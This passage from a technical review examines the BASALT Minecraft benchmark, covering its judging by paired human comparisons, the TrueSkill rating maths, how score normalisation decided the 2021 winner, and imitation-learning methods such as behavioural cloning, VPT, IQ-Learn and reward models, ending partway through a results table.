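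VPT made the tasks easier because teams could start from a model that could already move around a Minecraft world. Milani and colleagues report that all the 2022 solutions could do this, and that they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and how coherent their actions were. In 2021, a team could gain ground simply by getting its agent to move around sensibly, so the 2022 contest tested something different even though the instructions had barely changed.

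The organisers also replaced the public leaderboard. In 2021, site visitors and other participants compared agents while the contest was open, but there were too few comparisons for a reliable ranking, and the final order was completely different from the leaderboard's. In 2022, the organisers watched one recording per task themselves and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a random agent, 2 the baseline and 5 human level. These grades gave teams a rough idea of where they stood but did not affect the final result. To decide the final result, judges compared up to 50 teams in a first round and the best 20 in a longer second round.

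The organisers added ObtainDiamondShovel in 2022 so that newcomers could learn the software on a task with an automatic score. That score was the best of 20 episodes, which made it very generous. One of the VPT models finds a diamond in 20% of episodes. If episodes are independent, it has a nearly 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of finding at least one diamond in 20 episodes. An average would have shown that the model usually fails. Milani and colleagues kept the task for the 2023 benchmark so that developers could test ideas quickly without judges. They also thought it could help people who build reward models, who could compare their models with the task's known reward.

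The 2022 competition also added a definition of success. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced a $100,000 award for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks. An agent would reach human level on a task if judges preferred its videos to human demonstrations at least 50% of the time. The definition does not mention draws, which judges called in 28% to 44% of the 2022 comparisons, depending on the task. An agent exactly as good as a person, with the same share of draws, would win only 28% to 36% of its matches and miss the award. This did not affect the outcome, because no agent came close to the human players.

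The 2023 benchmark has no deadline or prizes, and no organisers retrain the agents. Instead, developers follow five rules: they give the agent only pixels, leave the environments unmodified, use the published seeds, rate agents with TrueSkill, and have people do the final judging. They may also simplify the agent's set of actions, for instance by removing nonsensical combinations, if they do the same for every method they compare. Milani and colleagues supply the judging website and recordings of 17 earlier agents, two of them human experts, for new agents to be compared against. But the benchmark doesn't limit computing or feedback, so if a new agent beats the 2022 entries, the judges' verdicts don't show whether its method is better or its developers used more of either.

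### Juries and public votes

In BASALT, people judge the agent's behaviour, and they see it wander, dig and break things on the way to its result. Judges in other Minecraft contests assess only what a program has built.

In the Generative Design in Minecraft competition, which Christoph Salge and colleagues described in 2018, programs generate whole settlements and a jury scores them on set criteria. Milani and colleagues, in their account of BASALT 2022, say the goal is to generate settlements that are functional and believable.

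A jury that scores each entry separately has to know what a given score means. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues give this as a reason for using comparisons. They ask how to score an agent that only partly completes a task, and how to keep that score consistent with other agents' scores. One solution was the 1-to-5 grades from 2022, which tied three points on the scale to known performers. However, as Shah and colleagues point out, scores from comparisons are meaningful only within the group of agents compared, so BASALT's 2021 and 2022 scores cannot go on one scale. Jury scores from different years could, but only if the jury's standards stayed the same.

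MC-Bench, short for Minecraft Benchmark, uses public votes to judge what language models build in Minecraft, as described in *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models*. The models receive a prompt such as "a hot dog" or "a coffee mug", or a longer description of a scene, and write code that builds it. Visitors then vote for the better build without knowing which model made it. The models do not walk around, look at the world or place blocks one at a time, so they are not agents in the way BASALT's entries are, and doing well on MC-Bench does not show that a model can find a cave.

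The site ranked models by how often they won. According to FavTutor's *People are Testing AI Models with Minecraft Builds* (March 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first with an 86% win rate, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 Preview. Visitors had voted on more than 10,000 builds, and another 20,000 had yet to be voted on. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

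A win rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the opponents, because an 86% win rate against weak models is less impressive than one against strong models. FavTutor considers the leaderboard accurate because the leaderboard's creator finds that it matches his experience of the models. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's impression and could easily reflect the same tastes as the votes.

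A similar project, MineBench, is billed as a test of spatial reasoning. Models either give the coordinates of each block or call a simple tool that places blocks, boxes and lines. Visitors again vote on pairs of builds, but the site's rating system accounts for uncertainty and ranks models by a cautious estimate of their skill. Its front page has shown a match between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so public voting on Minecraft builds continued into 2026.

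## How paired verdicts become a ranking

A verdict on two videos ranks only two agents, on one task and in one world. The published verdicts from the 2022 competition cover 17 agents, which form 136 possible pairs on each task, and Milani and colleagues report that even the busiest judge gave only about 10% of the answers. To award prizes, the organisers had to turn these scattered verdicts into a rating for each agent on each task, then combine each agent's four ratings into one score. In 2021, the winner depended on how they combined the ratings.

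### Comparisons instead of marks

Apart from the problem of what mark a half-finished task deserves, separate marks would depend on how strict each judge is. Suppose each judge's mark is

mark = quality of the video + leniency of the judge

If a lenient judge scores agent A and a harsh judge scores agent B, the difference between the scores reflects the judges' leniency as well as the agents' quality. If one judge compares videos of both agents, that judge's leniency affects both equally and cancels out. A rating system then corrects for the strength of each agent's opponents, which a plain win rate does not.

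### How TrueSkill models a match

BASALT uses TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel developed at Microsoft to match players of similar ability in online games. *TrueSkill* represents the current estimate of a player's skill, which can't be observed directly, as a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its mean, μ, is the best guess, and its standard deviation, σ, expresses the uncertainty, with about a 95% chance that the true skill is within two standard deviations of the mean. By default, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33.

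TrueSkill models a player's performance in each match as a random draw from another bell curve, centred on the player's skill, with a standard deviation called β that defaults to 25/6, or about 4.17. The player with the higher performance wins. In BASALT, this noise has to cover both an agent's luck in a single recording and differences between judges. TrueSkill uses only the verdict, so it cannot separate the two.

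If the skills s(A) and s(B) were known exactly, the chance of A beating B would be

P(A beats B) = Φ[(s(A) − s(B)) / (√2·β)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because both performances vary. An advantage of one β gives the stronger player about a 76% chance of winning.

In practice the skills are uncertain, so the formula uses the two means and adds the uncertainty to the noise:

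P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / c], where c = √(2β² + σ(A)² + σ(B)²)

The larger the uncertainty, the closer the prediction is to 50%.

### One update by hand

Suppose a judge has to choose a winner between two new agents, both with the default rating. Then c = √(2 × 17.36 + 69.44 + 69.44) ≈ 13.18.

The update depends on how surprising the result was. Let t be the winner's mean minus the loser's mean, divided by c. Here t is 0, because the agents started level. Herbrich and colleagues calculate two correction factors from it:

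v = φ(t) / Φ(t) and w = v·(v + t)

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. With t = 0, v = 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.798, and w is about 0.637. The new ratings are:

- winner's mean: 25 + (σ²/c)·v = 25 + (69.44 / 13.18) × 0.798 ≈ 29.2
- loser's mean: 25 − 4.2 ≈ 20.8
- both standard deviations: σ·√(1 − (σ²/c²)·w) = 8.33 × √(1 − 0.4 × 0.637) ≈ 7.2

The winner now has about a 76% chance of winning a rematch. If the two skills were known exactly and differed by the same 8.4 points, the chance would be about 92%.

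If the agents have a rematch and the first loser wins, the result is more surprising than the first, so t is about −0.72, v rises to 1.30 and each mean moves by 5.7 points instead of 4.2. The second winner ends up on 26.5 and the first on 23.5, although each has won once. The order of the verdicts affects the ratings because TrueSkill processes them one at a time and approximates the result with a new bell curve each time. A method that fitted both verdicts at once would rate the agents equally. The effect should matter much less after hundreds of verdicts, but it is one reason not to read much into small gaps between ratings.

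TrueSkill can also add a little uncertainty before each match, in case a player's skill has changed. In *TrueSkill Skill Rating System*, Graepel mentions a later extension, TrueSkill Through Time, that tracks such changes. BASALT doesn't need either, because a submitted agent stays the same from one match to the next.

### What a draw tells the system

To allow for draws, TrueSkill uses a margin ε. One agent wins if its performance is more than ε above the other's, and otherwise the match is a draw. The margin comes from the share of draws expected between two equally skilled agents:

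P(draw) = 2Φ[ε / (√2·β)] − 1

With 10% draws, ε is about 0.74 points. With 40% it would be about 3.1.

*TrueSkill* (Lee, 2018), the documentation for a free Python version of the system, works through a win and a draw between two new players with the 10% setting. A win now takes the winner's mean to 29.4 instead of 29.2, because the winner must have been ahead by more than the margin. A draw leaves both means at 25 but cuts both standard deviations to 6.46, compared with 7.17 after a win. The draw reduces uncertainty more because it is good evidence that two unknown agents are close in skill, whereas a win could mean the winner is slightly or much better.

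Milani and colleagues call draws "uninformative" and collected extra verdicts for the animal pen and house tasks, where judges declared more draws. Draws do give TrueSkill some information, but they don't help much to rank similar agents.

### The comparison with Elo

Elo is an older rating system that Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959. It keeps a single number for each player and updates it after every game:

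new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings. K sets how much ratings can change after each game. With K = 24, which Herbrich and colleagues describe as a good and stable choice, a player gains 12 points for beating an equally rated opponent. The loser always loses as many points as the winner gains.

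Elo has no measure of uncertainty, so a newcomer's rating moves as much as that of a player with a thousand games. Chess organisations get around this by treating a rating as provisional until the player has completed a set number of games, such as 20. In TrueSkill, the step size depends on σ, so a new agent's rating moves quickly and an established agent's hardly moves. The systems also treat draws differently. In Elo, a draw between equally rated players changes neither rating.

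Most current versions of Elo replace the bell curve with the similar logistic curve. The formula for the win probability then has the same form as the one for the simulated judge on Treechop, with an agent's skill in place of an episode's total reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in reward modelling.

Herbrich and colleagues tested both systems on games from the trial version of Halo 2, a shooting game. In one-on-one games, the two predicted the wrong winner almost equally often, Elo 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. Each system then predicted the fifth of the games that the other had rated most evenly matched. Elo got 40.6% of these predictions wrong and TrueSkill 30.8%. So TrueSkill was better at recognising close matches, at least in its developers' own test on people playing a different game.

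In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to Elo mainly because it can handle more than two agents in a match and because it estimates uncertainty. BASALT's judges saw only two agents at a time, so the first advantage went unused. The second is an advantage over Elo because uncertainty estimates help organisers decide which videos to show next, though an earlier system called Glicko also provides them.

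### Choosing the next pair

Ranking 17 agents takes at least 49 verdicts, even if every verdict is a reliable win or loss. There are 17! possible orders, each verdict can at best halve the number that remain, and 17! lies between 2⁴⁸ and 2⁴⁹. In 2022, the organisers used 682 to 914 verdicts per task. Noisy verdicts and closely matched agents probably account for most of the difference, so it is important not to waste judges' time on pairs with an obvious winner.

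In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues planned to pick the matches that would add the most information on average. The 2022 judging site likewise chose pairs to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. Suppose an agent has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, and the organisers can match it against either of two well-established opponents, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the opponent's mean is also 30, the outcome is uncertain, and a win or loss reduces the agent's standard deviation from 3.00 to 2.80. If the opponent's mean is 15, the agent has about a 99% chance of winning, and the expected win reduces it only to 2.98, although the judge spends just as long watching.

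Herbrich and colleagues point out that the matches players enjoy most are also the most informative, since both have unpredictable results. This is only partly true of the formula they use to find good matches:

quality = √(2β²/c²) × exp[−(μ(A) − μ(B))² / (2c²)]

Two new players get a match quality of 44.7%. Two players with equal means and standard deviations of 0.7 get about 99%, because their ratings are certain enough to show that they are well matched. But a match between them would lower their standard deviations by only about 0.003, compared with more than 1 for the new players. A benchmark that chose matches only by quality would keep showing pairs whose ratings were already well established, so it also has to favour agents with uncertain ratings.

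Choosing pairs this way makes raw win rates misleading, since strong agents mostly meet other strong agents. The best and worst agents also rarely meet, so the gap between them depends mainly on their results against agents in the middle.

The organisers stopped collecting verdicts when the ranking was reasonably stable. In 2021, this took thousands of verdicts and left a typical agent's score with a standard deviation of about 0.7, according to Shah and colleagues. The gap between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1 (√2 × 0.7), so an agent that leads by one point has roughly an 84% chance of really being better.

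### Combining four tasks

An agent's ratings on the four tasks are separate, and they may be spread out very differently. If the agents differ by 20 points on one task and by 2 on another, a simple average would mostly reflect the first. The organisers therefore rescaled the means within each task:

normalised score = (x − m) / max(d, 1)

Here x is the mean of the agent's TrueSkill rating, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of x across all agents on that task. d measures how much the agents differ, while σ measures how uncertain one agent's rating is. The final score is the average of the four normalised scores.

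The 2021 proposal divided by d instead of max(d, 1), which would have given the scores on every task the same spread. Shah and colleagues added the floor of 1 because agents may all behave much the same on a task. In that case d is tiny, and dividing by it would turn trivial differences into large ones.

In 2021, the best and worst BuildVillageHouse entries were only 0.30 points apart, well within the uncertainty of a single rating. Without the floor, team mina's 0.18 on this task would have become about 1.97, counting as much as an outstanding result on another task.

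BASALT computes the final score from the means (μ) alone, so the uncertainty estimates (σ) do not directly affect the prizes. A lucky agent with an uncertain rating gets as much credit as an agent with the same mean and a well-established rating, though this does little harm if every agent has had enough matches. Xbox instead showed players a cautious estimate, μ − 3σ, which starts at 0 and rises only as the system becomes more certain.

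### How one task decided the 2021 result

The next table shows the top four entries from 2021. The first five columns of numbers come from Shah and colleagues. The last two are averages recalculated from their rounded scores, the first without MakeWaterfall and the second with all four tasks but with the floor removed.

| Team | FindCave | Make­Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Official average | Without MakeWaterfall | Without the floor |
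|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

KAIROS won because of MakeWaterfall. Without that task, its average would have been slightly below zero, and it would have come fourth, with obsidian first. KAIROS would still have won if any one of the other tasks had been left out instead.

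The floor mattered just as much. The scores for the other three tasks have standard deviations of about 0.55, 0.75 and 0.09, so the floor must have applied to all three and reduced their influence. Only MakeWaterfall had the full spread of 1. Under the rule in the original proposal, obsidian would have won easily and KAIROS would have come fourth. The house task does not explain all of this difference. Without it, and with the other three tasks fully normalised, obsidian still scores highest at 1.16, followed by NotYourRL at 1.02 and KAIROS at 0.87.

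There is a reasonable case for either team. KAIROS's lead of 2.6 on MakeWaterfall was far too large to be noise, and ranking by place alone would have given it no more credit than mina's 0.03 lead on the house task. But an average can give one exceptional result as much weight as several good ones. Obsidian came first or second on all four tasks, and the organisers had said they wanted to encourage general methods.

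KAIROS's official lead over obsidian was also very small, at 0.06. If each team's score on each of the four tasks has an independent error of about 0.7, the gap between two teams' averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5. KAIROS therefore has only about a 55% chance of truly being ahead, even if one accepts the scoring rule. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the evaluation could plausibly have changed the order of the top three.

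The 2022 result depended much less on any single task. GoUp would still have won if any one of the four had been left out. The text of Milani and colleagues' paper gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but the task scores in their table (0.31, 1.21, 0.28 and 1.11) add up to 2.91. The table's average of 0.73 matches those scores, so it is the better figure to use.

### What the scores cannot show

TrueSkill's win probabilities depend only on the difference between two skills. Adding ten points to every agent's skill would not change any prediction, so the verdicts cannot be used to measure the agents' overall level. If every agent stood still and the judges called every match a draw, all the agents would keep their starting rating of 25. After normalisation, a score of zero is the average for the group being compared, however good or bad that group is.

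KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021 and GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 are not directly comparable. The 2022 calculation appears to have included two human experts, since the listed programs' average scores add up to about −3 without them. The experts, who averaged 2.43 and 2.17, raised the mean and increased the spread, which pushed the programs' scores down and closer together. KAIROS entered again in 2022 with a different method and averaged −0.36, but that does not show that its new agent was worse than its old one. Judges would have to compare recordings of both agents to find out.

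The experts provide a reference point within 2022, because their ratings show how far each agent was from people on the same scale. But a single rating per task can still hide patterns in the verdicts. Judges might consistently prefer house A to house B for its tidiness, B to C for its location, and C to A for its style. TrueSkill would then rate the three about equal and predict close matches, although each match had a clear favourite.

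A rating also doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. GoUp could have scored 1.21 on MakeWaterfall by making a waterfall in every episode, or by making one occasionally while its rivals got stuck on the mountainside.

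## Learning from human demonstrations without a reward

The teams in the 2022 competition trained their agents mainly on recordings of people doing the four tasks.

### The BEDD recordings

Twenty contractors and three members of the BASALT team made the recordings between April and July 2022. Milani and colleagues later published them as part of BEDD. The collection contains 26 million pairs, each with an image and the action the player took at that moment.

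| Task | Videos | Episodes | Hours | Average length | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 4,176 | 97 | 84 seconds | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 2,708 | 89 | 119 seconds | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 778 | 85 | 391 seconds | 92% |
| All four | 13,928 | 13,128 | 361 | 99 seconds | 95% |

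The dataset has more videos than episodes because the recording software started a new file every five minutes. The file names did not reliably show which files belonged to the same episode, so Milani and colleagues matched them with a rule that they estimate is wrong less than 1% of the time. Each task has about the same number of hours of video, but there are seven times as many cave-search episodes as house-building episodes.

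An episode counts as a success if the player ended it, instead of dying or running out of time. Nobody checked every result, so the percentages mostly show how often players thought they had finished. One FindCave episode counts as a success because the player pressed Escape after less than two seconds, probably by mistake. In 67 others, the player found a cave, explored it, then left to look for more instead of ending the episode. These count as failures, and an agent that copies them will learn to leave caves after finding them.

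Milani and colleagues found other oddities. Some players built a waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out. One FindCave video lasts over three minutes, but its recorded actions cover only 20 seconds. They estimate that all such cases make up less than 1% of the data and doubt that these affect training, but they recommend removing or checking them. They found these cases by sorting the episodes on various measures and looking at the extremes. This method would easily miss an episode of normal length in which the player built an ugly house or penned only one sheep.

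Sources also disagree on the size of the collection. BEDD's figure is 361 hours, but Milani and colleagues mention over 600 hours of demonstrations in their account of the 2022 competition. Ishida (2024) also gives 600 hours in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, a doctoral thesis by a member of team voggite. Neither Milani and colleagues nor Ishida explains the difference. The lower figure fits the published data, since 361 hours at 20 images per second comes to 26 million images. The recordings take up 651 GB, so someone may have confused gigabytes with hours, but this is only a guess.

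### Behavioural cloning and its errors

In behavioural cloning, the policy gives each possible action a probability based on the images so far, and training raises the probabilities of the actions the players took. For a recording of T steps, it minimises

loss = −[log π(a₁ | o₁) + log π(a₂ | o₁, o₂) + … + log π(a_T | o₁, …, o_T)]

where o is an image, a is the player's action and π is the probability that the policy gave to that action. A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave the right action a probability of 90%, and about 2.30 if it gave it 10%.

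The loss counts every step equally, although some matter much more than others. In FindCave, players pressed Escape to end the episode in about one image out of 1,300. A policy that has not learned to recognise caves gets the lowest loss by pressing Escape with a probability of 1 in 1,300 at every step. Over the 3,600 steps of a full episode, it would have about a 94% chance of ending the episode early, wherever it was.

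According to Shah and colleagues, team obsidian let its 2021 agent end an episode only when the probability of doing so passed a threshold. In 2022, team voggite gave rare actions more weight in the loss. Obsidian also deleted the steps in which the player did nothing, presumably so that the agent wouldn't learn to stand still. The example code for the BEDD benchmark does the same.

Another problem is that the policy trains on situations people got into but has to act in situations it gets itself into. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) points out that small errors can quickly compound once the agent leaves the situations in the demonstrations. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, it has only a 3% chance of completing 3,600 steps without one. If it recovers immediately each time, it will make about 3.6 mistakes on average. But if the first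 mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it acts wrongly from then on, it will spend an average of about 2,600 steps acting wrongly. Real agents fall between these two cases, depending on how well they recover.

Ishida reports that the cloned agent the organisers supplied as a baseline in 2022 explored fairly well but tended to start digging when it got stuck in a dead end, which is not an allowed way to find a cave. It was also bad at turning back. Experienced players probably don't get stuck often, so the recordings would contain few examples of how to get out.

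It is also hard to know when to stop training. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes an agent trained by cloning that came fifth in the 2019 MineRL competition. Its performance varied significantly with when training stopped, and BASALT teams had no automatic score to help them choose when to stop.

### Video PreTraining

Cloning works better with more data, and the internet has a huge supply of Minecraft videos, but these videos do not show which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) solved this by training a separate network to work out the actions from the images.

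This network, called an inverse dynamics model, infers each action from the images before and after it. If the view shifts to the left, for example, the player must have turned left. Inferring a past action is much easier than predicting a player's next one, which requires guessing what the player wants. Baker and colleagues trained the network on 1,962 hours of contractors' play, with the key presses recorded. On recordings it had not seen, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings might have been enough.

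The team then collected about 270,000 hours of online video and filtered out unsuitable material, such as videos with the player's face in the corner. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours with actions, and the team trained VPT on them by ordinary behavioural cloning. The training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

The resulting model could chop trees, swim and craft simple items, but in an hour of play it made only 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of recordings, in which contractors built basic houses. After this, it also made wooden and stone tools. These results are item counts, so they show that the model got better at crafting but give little information about its houses.

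The loss did not consistently track performance here either. After seven passes through the online videos, VPT's loss on the contractors' recordings began to rise, which usually suggests that more training is making a model worse. But later versions still performed better after fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues write that this inconsistency often made progress "slow and hard-won".

The model pretrained on videos got much further when it was then trained with a reward. It received points for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and it eventually made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for human players. A model trained from scratch with the same rewards earned almost no points. The pretrained model had learned enough from videos to obtain some rewards, and from those it learned to do things that it did not do after cloning alone. The BASALT teams had the pretrained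 model but no reward function with which to train it further.

The 2022 baseline was VPT fine-tuned separately on the recordings for each BASALT task. Ishida traces many of its failures to its short memory, which covers only the last 128 images, or 6.4 seconds of play. In MakeWaterfall, the agent has to climb a mountain, empty its bucket and climb down to take the picture. The views on the way up and down are similar, and the main clue to what it should do next is whether the bucket in its hand is full. The baseline tended to empty the bucket in random places and carry on exploring.

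VPT did no better at building. In the animal pen task it explored while occasionally dropping fences, and in the house task it ran around leaving materials on the ground. A person takes about two minutes to build a pen, which is almost 20 times the length of VPT's memory. The team Voggite partly solved this with hand-written code. Once its agent had used an item in one of the building tasks, the code made the agent move less and place more blocks.

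### IQ-Learn and a longer memory

Obsidian had already given its agent a longer memory in 2021. It also replaced behavioral cloning with IQ-Learn, which accounts for where each action leads.

IQ-Learn trains a network to give each action a number, Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. Nobody supplies the reward. The method looks for Q-values under which the demonstrators' behaviour makes sense, then derives both the reward and the policy from them. The policy chooses each action with probability

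π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / exp V(s), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all available actions, and V(s) measures how good the situation is overall. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the value of the situation it leads to:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·V(s′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If several next situations are possible, the formula averages over them.

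Suppose the agent can only walk or dig, with Q-values of 2 and 0. It walks with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. If walking leads to a situation with a value of 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the reward for walking is 2 − 0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.52.

Training chooses the Q-values that maximise

J(Q) = E_demo[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ)·E_start[V(s₀)]

The first term averages over the demonstrators' actions and rises when those actions have higher rewards. The function φ limits the benefit of making a reward very large. The second term averages over starting situations and prevents the method from simply raising every Q-value. IQ-Learn trains only one network, which makes training more stable than in earlier methods that train two networks against each other, such as the discriminator-based method that Kostrikov and colleagues studied.

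Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn outperformed earlier methods by three to seven times on a set of Atari games, though the account of the 2021 competition, which Garg co-wrote, claims an improvement of "orders of magnitude". The rewards IQ-Learn recovered also closely matched the real ones. But the researchers could check this only in environments with a known reward, so it is not clear how well the recovered rewards matched what people wanted in BASALT.

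Obsidian used a version that trains on the agent's own play as well as the demonstrations. This should help with compounding errors, because the agent also trains on situations it reached through its own mistakes. The team added a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries information from one step to the next. With it, the agent learned to swim, which requires repeating the same action many times. In MakeWaterfall, it learned to stay near the waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off, which Shah and colleagues call a significant difference between success and failure on the task. Training on longer sequences was particularly helpful in MakeWaterfall.

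Obsidian used essentially the same method on all four tasks and came second overall. But the judges saw only the finished agent, so their verdicts do not show how much of its success came from IQ-Learn and how much from the LSTM.

### Copying the most similar situation

UniTeam, which came second in 2022, did very little training. Its agent searched the recordings for a moment that resembled its current situation, then copied what the player did next.

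The comparison uses VPT's internal summary of a situation instead of raw images. According to *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), which develops the same approach, one part of VPT's network turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and four further blocks combine this list with information from the previous 128 images to produce the summary.

The agent works as follows:

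1. Before the test, VPT converts every moment in the chosen recordings into a list of numbers, and the software stores each list with the player's action.
2. During the test, VPT converts the agent's current situation in the same way.
3. The software finds the stored list with the smallest distance to the current one, adding up the differences between the numbers.
4. The agent copies the player's actions from that point in the recording, one step at a time.
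5. The software searches again when the agent's situation has drifted too far from the recording, or after 128 steps.

The agent can recover from mistakes by searching again. If it ends up facing a wall, it can look for a player who faced a similar wall, whereas a cloned policy has to rely on what it learned in training.

After the competition, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues tested the method further in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023). On FindCave, the method succeeded 40% of the time using only the first 100 recordings. Three sizes of VPT, fine-tuned on the same recordings, succeeded 15%, 25% and 30% of the time. Each agent played ten episodes in each of 20 worlds, and the team repeated this three times.

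These figures do not show how the agents would have done in the competition. The team had removed the Escape action, so the agents did not have to recognise that they were finished. An image classifier counted an episode as a success if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave, and the team had picked worlds that contained caves. The 100 recordings are less than 2% of the FindCave data. More recordings might help a trained policy more than they help a search, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better with the full dataset.

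The search is also less useful when similar scenes come from different stages of a task. Malato and colleagues found that VPT's summaries depend heavily on what a scene looks like, which works well when the right action depends on the view, such as when walking around a lake. But a player looking at a village lawn may be about to build a pen or may have just finished one, and the agent could copy the actions from either stage.

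The method's main advantage is that its developers can give the agent a new task just by replacing the recordings, without further training.

### Reward models

Demonstrations show what people do, but they don't directly show which of two failed attempts is better, so some teams trained reward models on comparisons between short clips.

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula that Shah and colleagues suggested for simulating a judge on Treechop. The network assigns a reward to each step of a clip, and the formula converts the total rewards for two clips, R(A) and R(B), into the probability that a person will prefer A.

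For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability for the clip the person preferred. If A has a total of 1.2 and B has 0.2, the model gives A a 73% chance (with β set to 1). If the person prefers A, the loss is 0.31, and training changes the network slightly. If the person prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger change that raises R(B) and lowers R(A).

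The prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the network adds 0.1 to the reward at every step, clips of equal length gain the same amount and the predictions don't change. But an agent that can end its own episode would now receive an extra 0.1 for every step it stays in the game. That might encourage it to keep going even after finding a cave, just as the constant reward in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiment encouraged a robot to stay upright. A reward model can therefore predict every comparison correctly and still give the agent the wrong incentive to finish. Developers have to set the level of the reward in some other way, for example by rescaling it.

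In 2021, the team NotYourRL first trained a Q-network to imitate the demonstrations. It then repeatedly compared clips, trained a reward model on the results, trained the Q-network on the new rewards, and recorded more of the agent's play. The reward model agreed with the team's automatic labels more than 80% of the time but did not visibly improve the agent.

The labelling rules explain a lot of the result. They always ranked human clips above the agent's, even when the person walked past a cave and the agent walked into one. The reward model could have got these pairs right by recognising a person's smoother camera movements, without learning anything about caves. If 60% of the pairs were this easy and the model guessed on the rest, it would still be right 80% of the time. The rules also ranked later clips above earlier ones. This makes sense for a competent player, who usually gets closer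 to the goal, but if an agent falls into a hole and stays there, clips of it in the hole rank above clips from before it fell.

Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. They expect that real human feedback would have helped but did not test this, so the result is weak evidence against reward models trained on people's comparisons. The result is also inconclusive about the automatic labels, because the Q-network may have needed more training to benefit from the reward model, and no judges compared the agents trained with and without it.

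Accuracy on the training labels is the wrong way to check the reward model. A better test would be to ask people to compare a few hundred pairs of clips, then measure how often the model agrees with them. Both clips in a pair would come from the same agent, so the model could not succeed just by distinguishing people from programs.

Two teams tried to use human comparisons in 2022. One of them, KABasalt, planned to start with imitation and then train a reward model on people's preferences. According to Milani and colleagues, the team's main contribution was connecting VPT to existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning, which had incompatible interfaces.

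KAIROS extended IQ-Learn with human preferences in a method called Preference-Based IQ-Learning. During training, people compared videos of the agent's latest attempts. A reward model attached to VPT learned from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. One main part of the Q-network's loss favoured imitating the demonstrations, as in IQ-Learn, and the other favoured actions with a high learned reward. Additional terms kept the policy close to the demonstrators' actions and limited how much it changed between updates.

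Combining demonstrations with comparisons should give the agent the strengths of both. The demonstrations show it roughly what to do, and the comparisons cover situations that only the agent gets into. Both teams finished below the cloning baseline, but the gaps were small, and there was no version of KAIROS's agent trained without comparisons for judges to rate, so it is impossible to tell what effect the comparisons had.

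### Larger models trained on recorded play

Since then, researchers have moved to much larger models that also understand language. In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several such agents on recordings from the VPT project. They started with Qwen2-VL-7B, a general image and text model with about 14 times as many parameters as VPT. Before training on the recordings, the model was trained further on questions and captions about Minecraft. The resulting agents, called vision-language-action models, receive an instruction and an image and write their next action as text.

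The main agent, OpenHA, first writes a short plan, such as approaching a tree at a certain point on the screen, and then writes the key presses and mouse movements to carry it out. This could help with the problem Ishida saw in VPT, because the agent states what it is trying to do before it acts.

The recordings contained no such plans, so Wang and colleagues used rules to generate them from the players' actions. A program can often work out from recorded actions that a player was walking forward or chopping a tree. NotYourRL's labels also came from rules, but those rules had to decide which of two clips showed better play, which is much harder for a program.

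Wang and colleagues tested the agents on more than 800 tasks and measured how often they succeeded:

| Agent | Moving and interacting | Using menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| STEVE-1, which follows text instructions | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA, an earlier vision-language-action model | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| TextVLA, trained without plans | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
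| GroundingHA, where a large model picks targets and a small one acts | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
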